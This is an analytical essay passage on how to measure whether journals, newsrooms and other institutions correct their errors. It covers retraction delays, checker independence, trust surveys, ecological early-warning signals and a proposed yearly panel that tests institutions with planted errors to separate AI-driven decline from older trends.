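An institution may find an error, or hear about it from a reader, and still fail to correct it. For example, at the time of the audit by Topaz's team, publishers had taken no action on nearly all the papers found to contain invented references. A fairer measure would be the share of documented errors that still have no public response after a year. Publishers could game this measure with vague notices, so somebody would have to check that each response dealt with the error.

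PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers, lists 20,784 papers that had comments before journals retracted them, with a median of ten months from first comment to retraction (Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*). That median leaves out papers that journals should have retracted but never did. If a journal corrects half its known errors in ten months and ignores the rest, it has the same median delay as a journal that corrects all of them in ten months.

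Comparing publishers by their median delay between publication and retraction can be misleading. Oppenlaender found medians ranging from 41 days at the engineering society IEEE to 1,568 days at PLOS, but a publisher that retracts 20-year-old frauds will look slower than one that never retracts them. A better measure would be the share of all complaints made in a given year that led to a decision within 12 months, with unresolved complaints counted as failures.

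Even a prompt correction may not reach the people who relied on the error. Haohan Shi and colleagues at Northwestern University examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on Wikipedia (Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*). About a fifth had been added after the retraction without warning readers. When a citation predated the retraction, editors took a median of 3.68 years to correct it. In an earlier comparison of 2,830 retracted papers with similar unretracted ones, retraction did not reduce a paper's online mentions (Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022)). Mentions are an imperfect measure because some warn readers about the retraction. Researchers could instead ask doctors or chatbots about retracted findings.

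### Who does the checking

Two more indicators are the number of paid staff who do original checking and the amount of checking each item gets. Both matter because headcount can rise while checking per item falls. The staff count should come from payrolls, since job titles can mislead. A newspaper, for example, can keep its "reporters" while moving them from investigations to rewriting press releases. Springer Nature has increased its research-integrity staff to 75, according to InPublishing. That is one for every 41,000 submissions, although editors, referees and software also screen them.

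The other is independence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. A common approximation is that *n* checkers are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine checkers are worth two if *r* is about 0.44. The correlation has to be between errors, because good checkers will also agree when they are all right. Planted errors provide the data, since they show which mistakes each checker missed. In journalism, researchers can trace how many reports of an event go back to one news agency. Counting outlets would be misleading, because 50 newspapers that reprint one report have checked it once.

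### Trust surveys and country rankings

Trust surveys measure people's confidence in an institution, which may have little to do with its reliability. Investors trusted the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, but Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the American commission that investigated the crisis. Trust can also fall when an institution corrects its errors. The Canadian paediatric journal probably lost some readers' confidence by admitting that the patients it had described were fictional, but doing so made its record more accurate. Surveys are more useful for judging whether people will believe a correction.

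Press-freedom and democracy indices measure some of the conditions for correcting errors. Reporters Without Borders ranks 180 countries by combining a count of abuses against journalists with experts' answers to a questionnaire. The ranking can show that a government is jailing reporters, but not whether the reporters who remain free still find mistakes. The organisation changed its method in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

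The V-Dem project, which rates democracies, relies heavily on experts' judgements. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of the worldwide democratic decline found in expert ratings. Perhaps the experts had become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers disagree, and some kinds of decline, such as pressure on judges, are hard to count. But an index based mostly on opinions could fall because its experts have read alarming articles about AI, even if institutions had not weakened.

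A newer framework tries to distinguish working institutions from empty ones. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie Martin published it through Demos in October 2025, according to CAMD's *Demos reports on framework for tackling*. The framework rests on verification, deliberation and accountability. The Ecologist's *Speaking truth to power* explains these as a shared commitment to evidence, the ability to reason together in good faith, and the ability to hold power to agreed standards. *Verification, deliberation, accountability* describes how each can decline from "substantial" to "performative" and then to "simulated".

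These stages fit the problem well. A journal whose referees paste manuscripts into a chatbot still formally has peer review, but its verification is at best performative. The framework also requires that people can see these functions and trust them, so it shares some of the weakness of trust surveys, because a convincing simulation would be both visible and trusted. Planting errors would test verification more rigorously, but there is no equally simple test of whether a parliament deliberates.

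### Warning signs from ecology

Ecologists have a theory that as a lake or forest nears a tipping point, where it would suddenly change state, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Measurements of it then vary more widely, and each one resembles the last more closely. In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake and detected such signals more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing.

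The stock-and-flow model of uncorrected errors behaves in the same way, so in principle, slower recovery could warn of a point of no return.

In practice there is too little data. In the model, the correlation between one year's stock of errors and the next rises from about 0.77 at 60 new errors a year to 0.88 at 90. With twenty years of data, the first figure would have a standard error of about 0.14, too large to tell the two apart reliably. Monthly data wouldn't help much, because researchers would still see only a few recoveries in 20 years. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed that studying only systems that have collapsed makes such signals look more reliable than they are.

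Institutions differ from lakes in other ways too. An owner can close a newspaper in an afternoon, with no slowing down beforehand. Editors who see a warning may hire more staff or change what they report. And if a journal stops checking published papers, its retractions may settle near zero and hardly vary, which is the opposite of the expected signal.

The idea is more useful for backlogs, where recovery takes weeks or months. Most journals have surges, such as after a holiday or a conference deadline, and can record how long each one takes to clear. In the queue example, 20 extra manuscripts take one month to clear at 80 arrivals a month and four months at 95. This method doesn't require a tipping point, and it uses data that journals already have.

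### A yearly panel

A monitoring panel could follow the same randomly chosen journals, courts, agencies and newsrooms each year, testing whether they correct planted errors. An outside body should run the panel and keep the errors secret, because institutions would otherwise prepare for the test. The panel would also need new errors every year, since AI models can learn from published ones.

| Indicator | What to record each year | Would suggest damage from AI | Would suggest an older decline |
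|---|---|---|---|
| Correction delay | Share of complaints decided within 12 months | Slows most where AI-written submissions surge | Was slowing at the same pace before 2022 |
| Known errors left standing | Documented errors with no adequate response after a year | Grows mainly for invented references and similar errors | Grows equally for old problems, such as copied images |
| Catch rate | Planted errors found, false alarms and verdicts | Falls among checkers assigned to use AI | Falls equally among those working without it |
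| Refusals and backlog | Invitations per review, desk rejections, time to clear a surge | Worsens when AI-written submissions jump | Continues a trend from before chatbots |
| Independence | Overlap in the errors that checkers miss | Rises as checkers adopt the same model | Rises as owners merge newsrooms |
| Paid checking | Hours of original checking | Falls after AI replaces staff or takes readers | Falls after advertising or public funding dries up |
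| Reach of corrections | Share of users who know about a correction | Chatbots repeat errors that their sources have corrected | Users miss corrections wherever they look |

No single row would be enough. Referees who choose to use chatbots may be the busiest ones, who would have missed more errors anyway, so the panel should randomly assign some referees to work with AI and others to work without it. Old and new causes can also combine, as when a newspaper that lost its advertising years ago closes after losing its search traffic, so the panel should use records from before 2022, where they exist, to estimate how much AI adds to an existing trend. Silverchair's data on invitations go back to 2018, and the *BMJ* trials provide an even older baseline for catch rates.

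AI could improve an institution's results while weakening its staff's own ability to find errors. Suppose a journal's referees catch 30% of planted errors today, and five years later catch 60% with a chatbot but only 20% without one. The journal would be finding twice as many errors, but its referees would be less able to notice what the chatbot missed. Detecting this would require testing the same referees with and without the chatbot.
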